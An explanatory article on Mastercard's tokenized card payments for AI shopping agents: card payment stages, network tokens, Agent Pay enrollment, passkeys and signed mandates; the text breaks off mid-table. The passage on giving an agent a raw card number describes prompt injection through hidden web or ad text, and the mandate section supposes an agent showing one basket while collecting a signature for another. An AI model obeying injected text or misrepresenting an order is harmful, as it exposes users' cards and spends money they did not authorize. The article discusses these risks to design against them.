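# Tokenized card payments for purchases by AI agents: Mastercard's position and what it takes to carry it out

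## What Mastercard said in October 2026, and how card payments and tokens work

An AI shopping agent is software built on an AI model that finds products for a person and can complete the purchase. Agentic commerce is buying and selling in which an agent carries out some or all of the buyer's steps. The agent could pay with a card the person already holds, from a balance at a wallet company, by bank transfer, or in a digital currency. Mastercard, like its larger rival Visa, is a card network, a company that passes payment messages between banks and sets the rules for them. Mastercard's position is that agents should pay with the cards people have already chosen, in a protected form called a token.

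Mastercard took that position on October 29, 2026, the day it reported its third-quarter results to investors. *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026), an article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS, reports that the company wants agents to use tokenized versions of the cards consumers have chosen, so that the accounts' preferences, rewards and controls still apply. This is PYMNTS's paraphrase, which doesn't quote the company or name an executive, so it doesn't establish who spoke or their exact words.

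Michael Miebach, Mastercard's chief executive, mentioned the subject only in passing in his statement that day. Rijo (2026), in *Mastercard revenue gains 14% to $9.8bn as services rise 19%*, quotes the earnings release, where Miebach lists agentic commerce next to a new platform for moving money across currencies. He had been more direct a quarter earlier, when he told analysts on a July 30 call, "We really believe that cards will prevail in that world" (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Says Cards Will Power the Prompt Economy*, 2026). He reasoned that an agent changes who decides what to buy, but merchants still want a way of paying that works everywhere and behaves predictably, and consumers still need a way to challenge a purchase that software made for them. That argument supports cards in general, while the October position is narrower and concerns which card the agent uses.

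"Preserving" a chosen card would mean giving the agent a payment credential that leads to the same account the consumer would have used by hand. A payment credential is the data that identifies the account to be charged, such as a card number or a token standing for it. Whatever the bank attaches to that account then applies to the agent's purchase as well. Rewards are the clearest case, since the bank credits the usual points, miles or cash back for the purchase. Controls include spending limits, alerts and the button in a banking app that freezes a card. "Preferences" is vaguer, but it probably refers to the consumer's habit of using, say, one card for travel and another for groceries.

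Some of these carry over more easily than others. Miles accrue automatically once the charge reaches the right account, but a token contains no information about which of two cards earns more miles on a given flight, so the agent has to learn that some other way. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Consumer Choice at the Center of Agent Pay* (2026) reports that Chiro Aikat, co-president of Mastercard's US business, acknowledged in September that loyalty makes the agent's job more complex, because the agent will need to consider airline miles, rewards and return policies before it buys. Merchants set most return policies, and no card credential can preserve those.

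Mastercard would lose revenue if AI agents moved purchases to another way of paying, because much of its income depends on how much people spend on its cards and how many transactions it handles. The quarter's results showed no sign of this yet. Net revenue rose 14% to $9.8 billion, as Rijo reported, and spending and withdrawals on Mastercard-branded cards rose 7% in local currencies to $2.95 trillion. Revenue from the payment network grew 11%, partly because of higher prices, while revenue from services such as fraud prevention and data analytics grew 19%, according to Morningstar's *Mastercard 3Q Profit Rises on Payment Network, Services Growth* (2026). Mastercard did not break out revenue from its payment tools for AI shopping, the business that its October position is meant to protect.

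PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Earnings* (2026), a review of that season's results, concluded that merchants and the firms that process their payments need to prepare for tokenized purchases by agents. Understanding what they need to do requires knowing how a card payment works when no agent is involved.

### An ordinary online card payment

Suppose someone buys a $100 pair of running shoes from an online shop and types in the details of a Mastercard credit card. The person is the consumer and the shop is the merchant. The issuer is the bank that gave the consumer the card, and it approves or declines each payment. The acquirer is the bank or licensed firm that receives card payments on the merchant's behalf. The network connects the issuer and the acquirer. The processor is the firm that handles the technical side of payment messages for a merchant or an acquirer, and it is often the same company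 as the acquirer.

Mastercard's part in this is smaller than the logo on the card suggests. It lends the shopper nothing and credits no points; the issuer does both. The customers that Mastercard refers to in its accounts are largely banks, and by September 30, 2026 they had issued 3.8 billion cards under the Mastercard and Maestro brands, in Rijo's figures. Mastercard itself routed 49.3 billion transactions in the quarter, which works out at roughly 536 million a day. (American Express is built differently. It often acts as both the network and the issuer of the same card.)

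The payment for the shoes happens in separate stages, but newcomers tend to treat them as one because the shopper experiences only the first.

**Authorization** takes a second or two. The merchant's processor puts the card number, expiry date, security code, amount and some facts about the merchant into a message and sends it through the acquirer to the network. The network identifies the issuer from the first digits of the card number and forwards the request to it. The issuer checks that the account is open, the card hasn't been reported stolen, $100 of credit is left, the security code matches, and the purchase looks like this customer's usual behavior. Sometimes it also asks the consumer to confirm in the banking app. It then sends an approval or a decline back along the same route. If it approves the purchase, it sets aside $100 of the consumer's credit, which appears in the app as a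 pending charge, but no money has moved between banks yet.

**Clearing** turns the approval into a final charge. When the shoes ship, the merchant tells its processor to collect the payment, and the acquirer submits a record of the sale to the network, usually in a batch. The network works out the fees and passes the record to the issuer, which replaces the pending charge on the consumer's account with the final one. The final amount can differ from the authorized amount. For example, the merchant may clear the sale for less if it has run out of the socks in the same order. If the merchant never clears the sale, the hold lapses after some days and the consumer owes nothing.

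**Settlement** is the movement of money. The network adds up what each bank owes and is owed for the day's cleared sales, and the banks pay one another the net amounts. In a made-up but realistic example, the issuer pays $98 for the shoes and keeps $2 as interchange, the part of the merchant's card fee that goes to the issuer and helps pay for rewards. The acquirer deducts its own charge and the network's, and perhaps $97.50 reaches the merchant a day or more after clearing. The consumer pays the issuer later, when the credit card bill is due.

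(Some debit networks combine authorization and clearing in one message, so that the account is charged at once. The division of labor between the parties stays the same.)

Two features of this arrangement matter for agents. First, approval and payment happen days apart, and a sale can still be reversed after both. A consumer who disputes a charge can trigger a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment under network rules, weeks or months after the shoes have arrived. Second, the issuer has little information when it decides whether to approve a purchase. In a shop, the card's chip proves that the card is present, but online the issuer has to infer from the submitted card numbers and some circumstantial evidence that its customer submitted them.

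### Why a stored card number is a risk, and what a network token changes

Many online purchases don't require typing a card number, since the shop, streaming service or browser saved it last time. This is convenient, but it is also the weak point of paying by card online, because a card number is a secret that its owner has to reveal with every use. The same number works at almost any merchant that accepts the card, so anyone who copies it from one shop's database can try it at many others.

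The security code on a card gives limited protection because the card industry's data-security rules forbid merchants to keep it once the issuer has answered the authorization request. A merchant charging a stored card therefore commonly submits the number without the code, and the issuer has less evidence when deciding whether to approve the charge. After a theft, the issuer cancels the number and sends out a new card, and the next charge fails at every honest merchant that had stored the old number.

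An agent using a raw card number would make this worse, because it might buy from dozens of unfamiliar shops for one person and leave a usable copy of the number at each.

A network token is a substitute for the card number, issued through the card network and limited in where or by whom it can be used. It has the same length and format as a card number, so it fits into the same messages, but it comes from number ranges that the network reserves for tokens. The network keeps the table that links each token to the real card. One card can have many tokens at once, such as one in the owner's phone, one at a streaming service and one at a supermarket.

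To get a token, a company must first be approved by the network as a token requestor. A requestor can be a phone maker, a large merchant or a processor acting for small merchants. It sends the card's details to the network, which checks that the issuer agrees. The requestor then receives the token and can discard the card number. The network records what the token is for, so a token made for the shoe shop works only there.

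Now run the $100 purchase again with the shop holding a token in place of the number:

1. The shop, or its processor, obtains a cryptogram for this purchase. That is a code generated for a transaction that shows the token is being used by its rightful holder.
2. The token and the cryptogram go to the acquirer and on to the network inside an otherwise normal authorization request.
3. The network checks the cryptogram, and checks that this token is allowed in this setting. If either check fails, the payment normally stops there.
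4. The network looks up the real card number and forwards the request to the issuer, along with a note that it began with a token.
5. The issuer makes its usual decision on the usual account. The answer goes back with the token in it, so the shop never sees the card number.

The cryptogram is what separates a token from a mere alias. Schemes differ in detail, but in outline the code is

$$C = \mathrm{MAC}_K(\text{token},\ \text{counter},\ \text{transaction data})$$

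where *K* is a secret key and MAC stands for message authentication code, a short string that only a holder of the key can compute and that changes unpredictably if any input changes. When someone pays by phone, the phone computes *C*. When a merchant or a platform holds the token, the network typically generates *C* on request, after the requestor has proved its identity. The counter goes up with each transaction, so a thief who records one valid cryptogram and sends it again gets a refusal: the network has already seen that count.

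Suppose someone steals the shoe shop's entire customer file. The file would be worth money if it held card numbers, but if it holds network tokens, the network will reject them at any other merchant, and the thief can't produce fresh cryptograms for them. The issuer can shut off the shop's token without affecting the physical card or the tokens held elsewhere. If a customer loses the card, the network can link the existing tokens to the replacement number so that subscriptions continue.

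The protection has limits. Later charges in a subscription often run without a new cryptogram and rely on the token being tied to one merchant. The real card number still exists, and the consumer may have entered it on many other sites. A criminal who enrolls a stolen card gets a valid token, so the protection depends heavily on how carefully the issuer checks the enrollment request. And a cryptogram is evidence of who holds the token, not of whether the consumer wanted the purchase. That gap is minor when the consumer places the order but much larger when software does.

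### What a network token is not

The word "token" has several meanings in payments, and most of the confusion concerns three other products.

Processors had their own tokens before the networks did. When a small shop "saves" a card, it usually keeps a reference such as *tok_8841* that points to an entry in the processor's private vault, so a breach of the shop's database does not expose the card number. When a payment is due, the processor looks up the entry and, in the basic arrangement, sends the real card number to the acquirer and the network. The issuer sees an ordinary stored-card charge with no cryptogram, and the reference does not work at any other processor. A vault entry can also contain a network token in place of a card number. Merchants who believe they are ready for agents because their cards are "already tokenized" may have only processor tokens.

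A virtual card number is a real card number with no physical card. An issuer, or a technology company working with one, creates it with its own expiry date and security code. It works in a normal checkout form, so merchants need no preparation, which is its main attraction for agents. Its safety comes from limits the issuer sets, such as a single use, a ceiling of $120 or one named shop. Within those limits, anyone who has the card details can use them, because no cryptogram ties the number to a holder. Some virtual numbers charge an existing credit card account. Others draw on a separate prepaid balance, which may not be the account the consumer chose and would not automatically earn their usual points. Mastercard also combines virtual cards with tokens. The 2025 announcement of its program for agents describes a small textile business whose agent pays a foreign supplier with a "virtual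 corporate card token", meaning a token that stands for a virtual card (Mastercard, 2025).

Crypto tokens are different from network tokens. A stablecoin, for example, is a digital coin meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, recorded on a shared ledger called a blockchain. Whoever controls the coin has the money, so handing it over completes the payment, with no issuer to approve it and normally no network rule for reversing it. A network token has no value of its own. It points to an account, and a thief who cannot use it to get an approval gains nothing. The two are easy to confuse because Mastercard works with both. On the July call, its executives described stablecoins as a complement to payment networks rather than a replacement, saying that coins still need wide acceptance and consumer protections, PYMNTS reported. But when Mastercard talks about tokenized cards for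 agents, it means network tokens.

### Agent Pay from April 2025 to autumn 2026

Agent Pay is Mastercard's program for registering agents and letting them pay with "agentic tokens", its name for network tokens issued for use by a registered agent. Mastercard's own release gives the announcement date as April 29, 2025, though published accounts disagree on the year the program began.

The announcement said agentic tokens would build on the tokenization already used for contactless phone payments, stored cards and subscriptions. Agents would have to register and be verified before they could pay, and every party to a payment would be able to tell that an agent had made it. Microsoft was the first AI partner. IBM was to help with purchases between businesses, and Braintree and Checkout.com, two firms that handle online checkouts, were to extend the tokenization they already offered merchants.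 In an example from the release, a woman is planning her thirtieth birthday, and her agent buys her outfit and recommends the best way to pay, such as Mastercard One Credential, another of the company's products. That agent does more than use a card its owner has chosen, whereas the October 2026 position emphasizes the owner's choice.

Most of the program was still a plan until that September. By then, Mastercard was working with the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for standards that replace passwords, to develop a common way to confirm that a shopper had approved a payment's amount, merchant and product. In the last days of the month, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT. Fourez and Haymond (2025), two Mastercard executives, wrote in *Making agentic AI commerce a reality with embedded, trusted payments* that the launch opened OpenAI's platform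 to Agent Pay for the first time. They said that Citi and U.S. Bank cardholders could already use the program, that all other US Mastercard holders would be able to by mid-November, and that the rest of the world would follow shortly afterwards.

The first live payment took place in the same quarter. "Our first agentic transaction took place on our network this quarter," Miebach told analysts on October 30, 2025, according to Digital Commerce 360, a trade publication on online retail. He was presenting results for July through September, so he probably meant the third quarter of 2025. On the same call he confirmed the two banks, repeated the November date for the remaining US issuers, and said the rollout abroad would come in early 2026. American Banker's *Mastercard makes agentic AI a star of its services strategy* gives the same two dates.

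Those dates describe what Mastercard intended, and "enabled" means only that a bank's cards can take part in the program, whether or not the cardholders ever use an agent. Miebach was similarly upbeat about merchants in October 2025, when he presented a way for them to recognize certified agents without writing code and said that Mastercard had made it easy for merchants worldwide to benefit "on day one". A year later, the trade press still listed merchant and processor preparation among the requirements for tokenized agent purchases. The two accounts can both be true if recognizing an agent is easier than the rest of the preparation, but Miebach's claim looks optimistic.

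There is little evidence from 2026 about Agent Pay's use outside the United States. On July 30, Mastercard's chief financial officer, Mehra (2026), wrote in *Earnings review* that the company was scaling Agent Pay through live transactions "around the world", but he named no countries and gave no count. This is evidence that agents have made real payments on the network outside the United States. It does not show that the global rollout planned for early 2026 is complete, or that the payments are more than demonstrations. Mehra gave more detail about Agent Pay for Machines, a newer service on which Mastercard was working with more than 30 companies. It is meant for businesses whose software makes continuous payments to other software, by card, from bank accounts or in stablecoins.

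Industry-wide rules for card payments by agents were at an earlier stage. EMVCo, the technical body that manages the specifications for chip cards, released a draft framework for these payments around the start of September 2026 and asked for comments (EMVCo, 2026). Mastercard's program had been public for sixteen months by then.

Mastercard also disclosed a broad partnership with OpenAI alongside its October results. Miebach said the partnership includes Agent Pay and "goes well beyond" it, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026). The same article reports a second partnership, with the Chinese technology company Tencent.

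## Turning the consumer's card into a token an agent can use

Before an agent can use an agentic token to get the buyer of the running shoes another pair, its operator (the company that runs it) has to bring it into Mastercard's program, and the buyer has to enroll a card. Mastercard's list of products for developers has no entry for Agent Pay, so outsiders have to piece the procedure together from Mastercard's guides for merchants, its general documentation on tokens and the instructions of firms that connect agents to the program.

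### Registering and vetting the agent

Mastercard allows only registered agents to pay, a rule it puts under the heading "Know your agent". The phrase is a play on "know your customer", the identity checks banks run before opening an account. Registration gives each agent its own identity, which makes its payments traceable, according to Fourez (2025) in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*.

Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, lists what an agent must do to be certified. It must confirm who the consumer is and get explicit permission before starting a purchase. It must pay with tokens and never see or store the real card number. It must record exactly what the consumer asked for, including quantities and constraints, and pass that on. It must also follow privacy law and the network's rules on data. Certified agents go into a registry that merchants can consult.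 The operator also registers a cryptographic key, which websites can later use to recognize the agent.

These checks cover how an agent handles permission and data. They don't test whether it shops well, so a certified agent can still buy the wrong size. They also don't address what happens if the operator later replaces the agent's AI model, which could affect how accurately the agent records a request.

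Developers can also use Agent Sign-Up, which Mastercard announced in September 2025 as a simple way to identify their agents and access its services. Sign-up seems to involve much less than vetting, and Mastercard doesn't call it certification in the announcement.

Many agents are outside the program. Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce* describes open-source agents that people run on their own devices, such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, as real customers without network credentials, and advises merchants not to block them. It also lists ChatGPT's agent mode and Google's Gemini Shopping among agents that have known operators but no network credentials, while the *Level 1* guide uses ChatGPT and Gemini as examples of platforms that request tokens. The guides could both be right if one company runs several shopping products and has registered only some of them.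 They also date from around spring 2026, before Mastercard disclosed its wider partnership with OpenAI. Consumers can't tell from a familiar brand name whether a particular agent is registered.

### Enrolling the card

Basis Theory's *Agentic Credentials for Purchases* documents the consumer's side in detail. Basis Theory stores card data for other businesses and connects their agents to the Mastercard and Visa programs. For the shoe buyer, the steps are roughly these:

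1. The buyer chooses a card and types its number into a form in the agent's app. The form sends the number to Basis Theory's vault, so the operator's own systems never handle it.
2. Basis Theory asks Mastercard to enroll the card for use by an agent, and the issuer decides whether to allow it.
3. The buyer confirms that the card is theirs on a Mastercard page that opens in a popup window. Basis Theory then checks the result with Mastercard's servers and doesn't rely on the buyer's browser.
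4. Mastercard issues the agentic token, and the enrollment becomes active.
5. When the agent has something to buy, the buyer approves a maximum amount and an end date, again in the popup.
6. The operator's system collects a one-time card number, expiry date and security code, which stand for the real card, and the agent uses them at checkout.

Basis Theory has since replaced this system with one that adds a card without asking the consumer to verify it. The consumer now verifies the card when approving a purchase, if the network requires it. A thief could therefore add a stolen card before facing a check, but couldn't spend with it if the check works.

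It is less clear how carefully the issuer confirms the cardholder's identity. Mastercard's *MDES for Merchants* describes the company's general tokenization service, which merchants use to replace stored card numbers. A merchant must submit the card number and the expiry date, if the card has one. Mastercard recommends including the security code when a consumer adds a new card, and the merchant can also send the name and address as evidence for the issuer. The issuer can approve the request, decline it or ask for additional authentication, but Mastercard creates a token even in the last case and tells merchants they can treat that answer like an approval. If enrollment for agents works the same way, the popup is the main safeguard against stolen cards.

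A consumer can avoid part of this problem by starting at the bank. With Mastercard's *MDES Token Connect*, a cardholder signs in to the issuer's app, picks from a list of their own accounts and sends the chosen account to a token requestor they select. The issuer already knows who has signed in. Mastercard offers Token Connect for token requestors in general, so an agent's operator would have to support it.

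### What a passkey proves

Mastercard names payment passkeys as the method that leading agents use to authenticate consumers. A passkey replaces a password with a pair of keys. The consumer's device (or the password manager that syncs its data) keeps the private key, and the service that will check the consumer's identity keeps the public key. To approve something, the consumer unlocks the private key with a fingerprint, a face scan or the device's PIN. The device then signs a challenge, a random value that the service has just sent:

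$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{private}}(\text{challenge},\ \text{site}), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}_{\text{public}}(s,\ \text{challenge},\ \text{site}) = \text{true}$$

The public key can check a signature but can't make one, so a thief who copies the service's database can't use the key to forge signatures. The site's address is part of what the device signs, so a fake site can't collect a signature and use it on the real one. One-time codes sent by text message lack this protection, because people can be tricked into reading them out.

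A payment passkey approves card payments and is not used to sign in to a bank (Mastercard, *Payment Passkeys*). The consumer creates it once and can use it at any participating merchant (Mastercard, *Token Authentication*). An issuer that sets up the passkey for a customer must first verify the customer's details and record their consent (Mastercard, *Passkeys*). The phone or computer's operating system performs the fingerprint or face check.

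Some Mastercard cardholders will not use a passkey. In Basis Theory's system, Mastercard cardholders see only the popup, while Visa cardholders receive a code and then create a passkey.

A passkey shows that someone able to unlock the device approved a request at a particular moment. But the purchase may come later, as when the shoe buyer tells the agent to wait until the price falls below $80. In countries that require two-factor authentication, Mastercard expects the agent to authenticate the consumer when they give the instruction, because they may be asleep when the price drops. According to its playbook, for now consumers generally have to come back and complete such purchases themselves. The signed record of an instruction given in advance is called a mandate, which the next section covers.

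### Which limits apply to the token

In its marketing, Mastercard promises consumers full control. Fourez and Haymond wrote that an agent always acts within permissions and limits the consumer has defined. The wording in the technical guide is more cautious: tokens "may be single-use, merchant-specific, or time-limited depending on the authorization". Mastercard can also limit them by amount. Fourez mentions "programmable transaction-level controls" but doesn't list them.

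Vendors give more specific accounts. One is *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained* by Eco, which builds stablecoin payment tools and so has its own interest in how agents pay.

| Limit | What Mastercard documents | What vendors add |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Mastercard ties each purchase to an authorized Agent Pay interaction, which identifies the agent | Eco describes a token that belongs to one specific agent |
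| Merchant | A token can be specific to one merchant | Basis Theory requires a merchant in its newer system and doesn't allow changes to it; Eco also mentions limits by merchant category |
| Amount | A token can have an amount limit | Basis Theory subtracts each credential it issues from the approved total |
| Time | A token can have a time window | Basis Theory refuses new credentials after the end date |
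| Number of uses | A token may be single-use | Basis Theory issues one-time credentials |

All of Mastercard's documented limits on agentic tokens are optional except the link to an agent. A token with no amount limit appears to be possible, so knowing that an agent uses agentic tokens isn't enough to judge its safety.

It also matters who enforces a limit. Basis Theory applies the amount limit when it issues a credential, whereas Eco says that Mastercard checks the consumer's limits before the payment goes through. If a shop tried to charge $300 against a $120 approval, a check at the network would stop the charge, but a check made only when the credential is issued would not. Operators should find out which check they have, preferably by testing it.

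Tight limits also have drawbacks. If the shoes cost $115 and tax and shipping add $14, a $120 limit blocks a purchase the buyer wanted. In Basis Theory's newer system, issuing a credential uses up the allowance even if the purchase then fails, so a second attempt may need a new approval.

### What carries over from the original card

The funding account stays the same. Mastercard is responsible for the link between the token and that account, but can't ensure that the consumer or the agent picked the right card.

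Card rewards depend on the issuer's terms, and Mastercard doesn't guarantee them. The consumer should still earn the usual points, but bonus points are less certain. A bank that pays extra for sportswear goes by the merchant category in the payment message, and if an agent's operator bought the shoes itself and then charged the consumer, the bank would see the operator's category rather than the shop's. According to Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a certified agent can also send the shop an identity token that shows whom it is shopping for, but the shop has to build the systems to read the token and credit its own loyalty points. Otherwise the shop sees the agent as an anonymous visitor.

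The issuer still decides on every payment, so its spending controls, most clearly the credit limit, still apply. A card freeze is less certain to block an agent's payments, since some banks let recurring charges through on a frozen card, and consumers may want to ask how their bank treats tokens. An issuer can apply controls specific to agents, such as a lower daily limit than for the cardholder's own purchases, only if it can tell that an agent is paying. The agentic token exists partly to provide that information. Each bank decides whether to offer such controls.

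Like other network tokens, an agentic token should still work after a lost card is replaced, so the agent can usually keep paying. (Mastercard sells a separate service for updating card numbers that merchants have stored.) In some cases, such as when a bank reorganizes its number ranges, the token itself changes. Mastercard guarantees its own records, but the token requestor has to fetch the new token to keep its copy current.

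Mastercard states that chargeback rights and dispute procedures apply to agents' purchases as they do to others. The network's rules bind the banks, the issuer handles the complaint, and consumer law adds further rights in many countries. However, the playbook lists dispute resolution among the things that agents without network credentials lack. This probably refers to the extra evidence that a registered agent supplies, since a card payment made through an unregistered agent is still a card payment. A later section covers the harder question of winning a dispute about an agent's mistake.

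### Three other ways to give an agent a card

The simplest alternative is to type the real card number into the agent. This works at almost every shop and needs no enrollment, and it may be the only practical option with an unregistered agent. But the number stays in the agent's conversation history or memory, and the only spending limit is whatever the issuer applies to the account. Unlike ordinary software, an AI agent can also mistake instructions hidden in a web page's text for its owner's, an attack known as prompt injection. Mastercard warns merchants that even advertisements can carry such text. An agent that has a reusable card number could be tricked into entering it on a criminal's site, where a one-time token for a single shop would be of little use.

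Paying with a card that the shop has already stored would avoid that exposure, but Mastercard forbids it. Once either the buyer or the agent has signed in, the agent could click "pay with saved card" without seeing the number. Under Mastercard's rules, a registered agent may sign in to a consumer's account with a merchant but has to submit its own token to pay, whatever cards are on file.

Mastercard's main reason for the ban is that the issuer would see an ordinary stored-card payment and couldn't apply its controls for agents. Theft is a lesser concern, since the shop may well hold the card as a network token already. The ban is less convenient for consumers, who have to enroll a card that the shop already has. Enforcement is also weak. Mastercard says that agents manage the restriction and merchants don't need to do anything, so nothing in that arrangement stops an unregistered agent from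 using the stored card.

The closest competitor to the agentic token is a single-use virtual card. To the shop, it looks much like the agentic credential that Basis Theory issues, since both consist of a card number, expiry date and security code. Eco distinguishes the two by identity, because the agentic token is specific to one agent and a virtual card normally isn't. The agentic token also links back to the card the consumer chose, which a virtual card may not.

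For a one-off purchase from an unfamiliar shop, a virtual card from the consumer's own bank gives most of the protection today, without a registered agent. It is less suited to orders that need more than one payment. If the shop ships the shoes and socks separately and requests approval twice, the second request may fail. The agentic token is better for repeated purchases, or where the bank wants to treat agents differently from people.

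### How enrollment goes wrong

Charging the wrong card is the hardest failure to notice because the payment still goes through. If a buyer has enrolled a personal card and a business card, the agent may use whichever is the default, and the issuer will approve the charge. The buyer first notices when the charge appears on the wrong statement or the expected rewards points don't arrive. Two Mastercard cards from different banks carry the same network logo, so Basis Theory tells operators to display the issuer's card design. Mastercard also recommends showing the last four digits of the real card, since consumers may not know that a token with different digits exists.

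Basis Theory's older system doesn't prevent an operator from enrolling the same card twice, so a consumer could remove one entry and leave another that still works. Consumers also can't switch an existing token to a different card, so they have to enroll the other card. To correct a purchase already made, they generally need the shop to refund it and charge again.

An outdated token is declined at checkout even though the physical card works normally. The usual cause would be a missed update. When a token changes, Mastercard notifies the token requestor. If the requestor's server is down, Mastercard tries again within seconds and then after waits of 15 minutes, 30 minutes and 2 hours. An outage of more than about three hours could leave the requestor with an outdated token, and Mastercard warns that payments may then fail. The requestor can fix this by asking Mastercard for the token's current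 details.

Other expired data can cause a similar failure. Since March 2025, a cryptogram may expire five days after Mastercard generates it, so an agent waiting for a sale shouldn't collect one early. In Basis Theory's older system, an approval past its end date is still labeled "approved", and the error appears only when the agent's operator requests a credential. An operator that shows consumers the stored label can mislead them into thinking an expired approval still works.

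Late revocation is the most serious of these failures, because money can leave the account after the consumer has withdrawn permission. When a consumer removes a card from a merchant's website, the token stays active until the merchant sends the deletion request that Mastercard requires. The token would also stay active if an agent's operator were slow to pass on a removal, and deleting the agent's app from a phone may not trigger a request at all. Basis Theory says that removing an enrolled card blocks new credentials, but that doesn't settle whether the agent can still use one it has already collected.

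Going through the issuer is more direct because it can suspend or delete a token at the network without waiting for the operator, but finding the right token is difficult. American Express, which is often both network and issuer, lets cardholders see and manage all their authorized agents in its app. On Mastercard's network, each bank would have to provide a comparable list.

A charge can appear after the consumer removes the card even if revocation worked, because the shop may have obtained approval the day before the removal and submitted the final charge when the order shipped. The issuer can look up the authorization date to see whether the agent paid before or after the consumer withdrew permission.

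## Recording what the consumer authorized

Even after successful enrollment, neither the token's cryptogram nor the consumer's passkey proves that the consumer wanted a particular purchase. The cryptogram shows only who holds the token, and the consumer may have used the passkey days before the agent chose a product. Limits on the token help, but an agent asked to buy a $90 kettle could buy a $90 coffee grinder from the permitted shop without breaking any of them.

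Instructions that cover several purchases are harder still. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. A first purchase of $70 fits the instruction, and the next two may as well. A fourth could exceed the monthly limit, even though the credential is still valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong. The issuer could catch this only if it knew about the instruction, and merchants, issuers and networks don't routinely exchange that information today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

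A mandate is a signed statement of what the consumer has authorized the agent to buy or pay. Mastercard maintains Verifiable Intent, an open specification for creating and checking mandates. It developed the specification with Google and published it on March 5, 2026. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) presented it as a tamper-resistant record that consumers, merchants and issuers could all rely on.

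### The chain of signatures

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) describes a chain of signed credentials that runs from a credential provider to the user and from the user to the agent. Mastercard calls the links "layers". The credential provider is the company that supplies the payment credential, such as the issuer or a wallet company.

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
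|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | The user's identity (such as an email address), the last four digits of the card number, the card network, and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
| 2, when the user approves the final basket | User's device | The final basket and payment details | About 15 minutes |
| 2, when the user only sets limits | User's device | Limits on the basket and the payment, and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
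| 3, only when the user sets limits | Agent | The final payment details for the network, and the final basket for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

Each credential contains the public key needed to check the next one. With *K* for a public key, the full chain is

$$L_1=\mathrm{Sign}_{\text{provider}}(\text{identity},\,K_{\text{user}}),\quad L_2=\mathrm{Sign}_{\text{user}}(\text{limits},\,K_{\text{agent}}),\quad L_3=\mathrm{Sign}_{\text{agent}}(\text{final order})$$

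A merchant or network checking a purchase starts with the provider's public key, which it must already trust. It uses that key to verify layer 1, takes the user's key from layer 1 to verify layer 2, and takes the agent's key from layer 2 to verify layer 3. If anyone raises a limit after the user has signed, the signature on layer 2 no longer matches. A thief who copies the mandate can't use it, because completing a purchase requires proof of holding the agent's private key. The IETF's *SD-JWT VC* (2026), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, calls this kind of proof "key binding".

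The 30-day maximum for layer 2 is long. If an agent's private key leaked on the second day, a thief could sign orders within the user's limits for another four weeks. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a related specification with nearly the same structure, recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task, and the sample mandate in AP2's *Payment Mandate* lasts one hour.

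The chain also depends on what the user saw before signing. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the purchase to be shown on a "trusted surface", meaning a screen run by ordinary software with no AI model involved. The user then confirms with a fingerprint, a face scan or a similar check. If the agent controlled the screen, it could display one basket and collect a signature for another.

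### What the merchant and the network each see

The network needs to know how much to charge and whom to pay, and the merchant needs to know what to ship. Verifiable Intent gives each of them only its own part of the record, using a technique called selective disclosure. In the signed credential, a hash stands in for each value that may need to stay hidden. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the data but nobody can turn back into the data:

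$$d = H(\text{salt},\ \text{value})$$

The signature covers *d*. To reveal the value, the agent sends it with the salt, a random string, and the recipient recomputes *d* and compares it with the signed one. Without the salt, a recipient could guess the value by hashing the names of well-known shops until one matched.

When the user has only set limits, the agent signs layer 3 in two parts. One gives the network the amount, the payee and the card, and the other gives the merchant the basket. Both contain the hash of the same basket, so the parties can confirm that a payment belongs to a particular order without the network reading the order. AP2 also requires the merchant to sign the basket with a method that uses fresh randomness, because otherwise someone who had only the hash could test likely baskets against it.

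Hiding information this way helps keep shops from learning the consumer's spending limit, which is in the payment part. A shop that knew a buyer would pay up to $300 could quote $299. If the buyer has approved several shops, the agent also reveals only the one it is buying from. The limit is less protected when a merchant is its own payment processor, which AP2 allows, because the processor has to check the payment part and may learn the limit from it.

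### Approving a basket or setting limits

In immediate mode, the user reviews the exact basket and price and signs them. The agent only passes on the approval, so the mandate doesn't need to contain the agent's key and there is no layer 3. Mastercard's example is an order for three tennis balls at $5.99.

In autonomous mode, the user signs limits and does not need to be present after that. The agent picks the products, builds the basket and signs the final order itself. Only this mode works for an agent that waits for a price to drop or restocks a cupboard. Mastercard recommends immediate mode when the user is present and can review the purchase, and autonomous mode when the user wants to delegate the decision.

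A consumer with time to look should probably use immediate mode for anything expensive or hard to return, because a person who looks at the basket notices mistakes that automated checks miss. Most people seem to want to check purchases themselves. PYMNTS found that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize payments. Mastercard says only one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase autonomously.

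Immediate mode also adds the least to what already exists. AP2 notes that an ordinary online checkout can often replace it, because the user is there to approve the order. The main gain is a signed record of what the user approved.

A merchant doesn't have to accept the agent's judgment in autonomous mode. In one of AP2's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. If the ticket seller can't tell whether row 20 counts as close, it can refuse to proceed until the user returns and approves the actual seats, which turns the purchase into an immediate one.

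### A racket and some balls for under $300

Mastercard illustrates autonomous mode with the request "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". The agent first has to turn that sentence into limits that software can test. "Some balls" needs a number, and "a racket" may need a list of acceptable models. Under AP2, the agent must tell the user how it understood the request, and the user approves that interpretation before leaving.

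Suppose the agent proposes any one of three rackets and two cans of balls, and the buyer agrees. AP2 has published rules for testing each limit and assigns the tests to different parties. Applied to this purchase, they give:

| Limit | What the racket mandate contains | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
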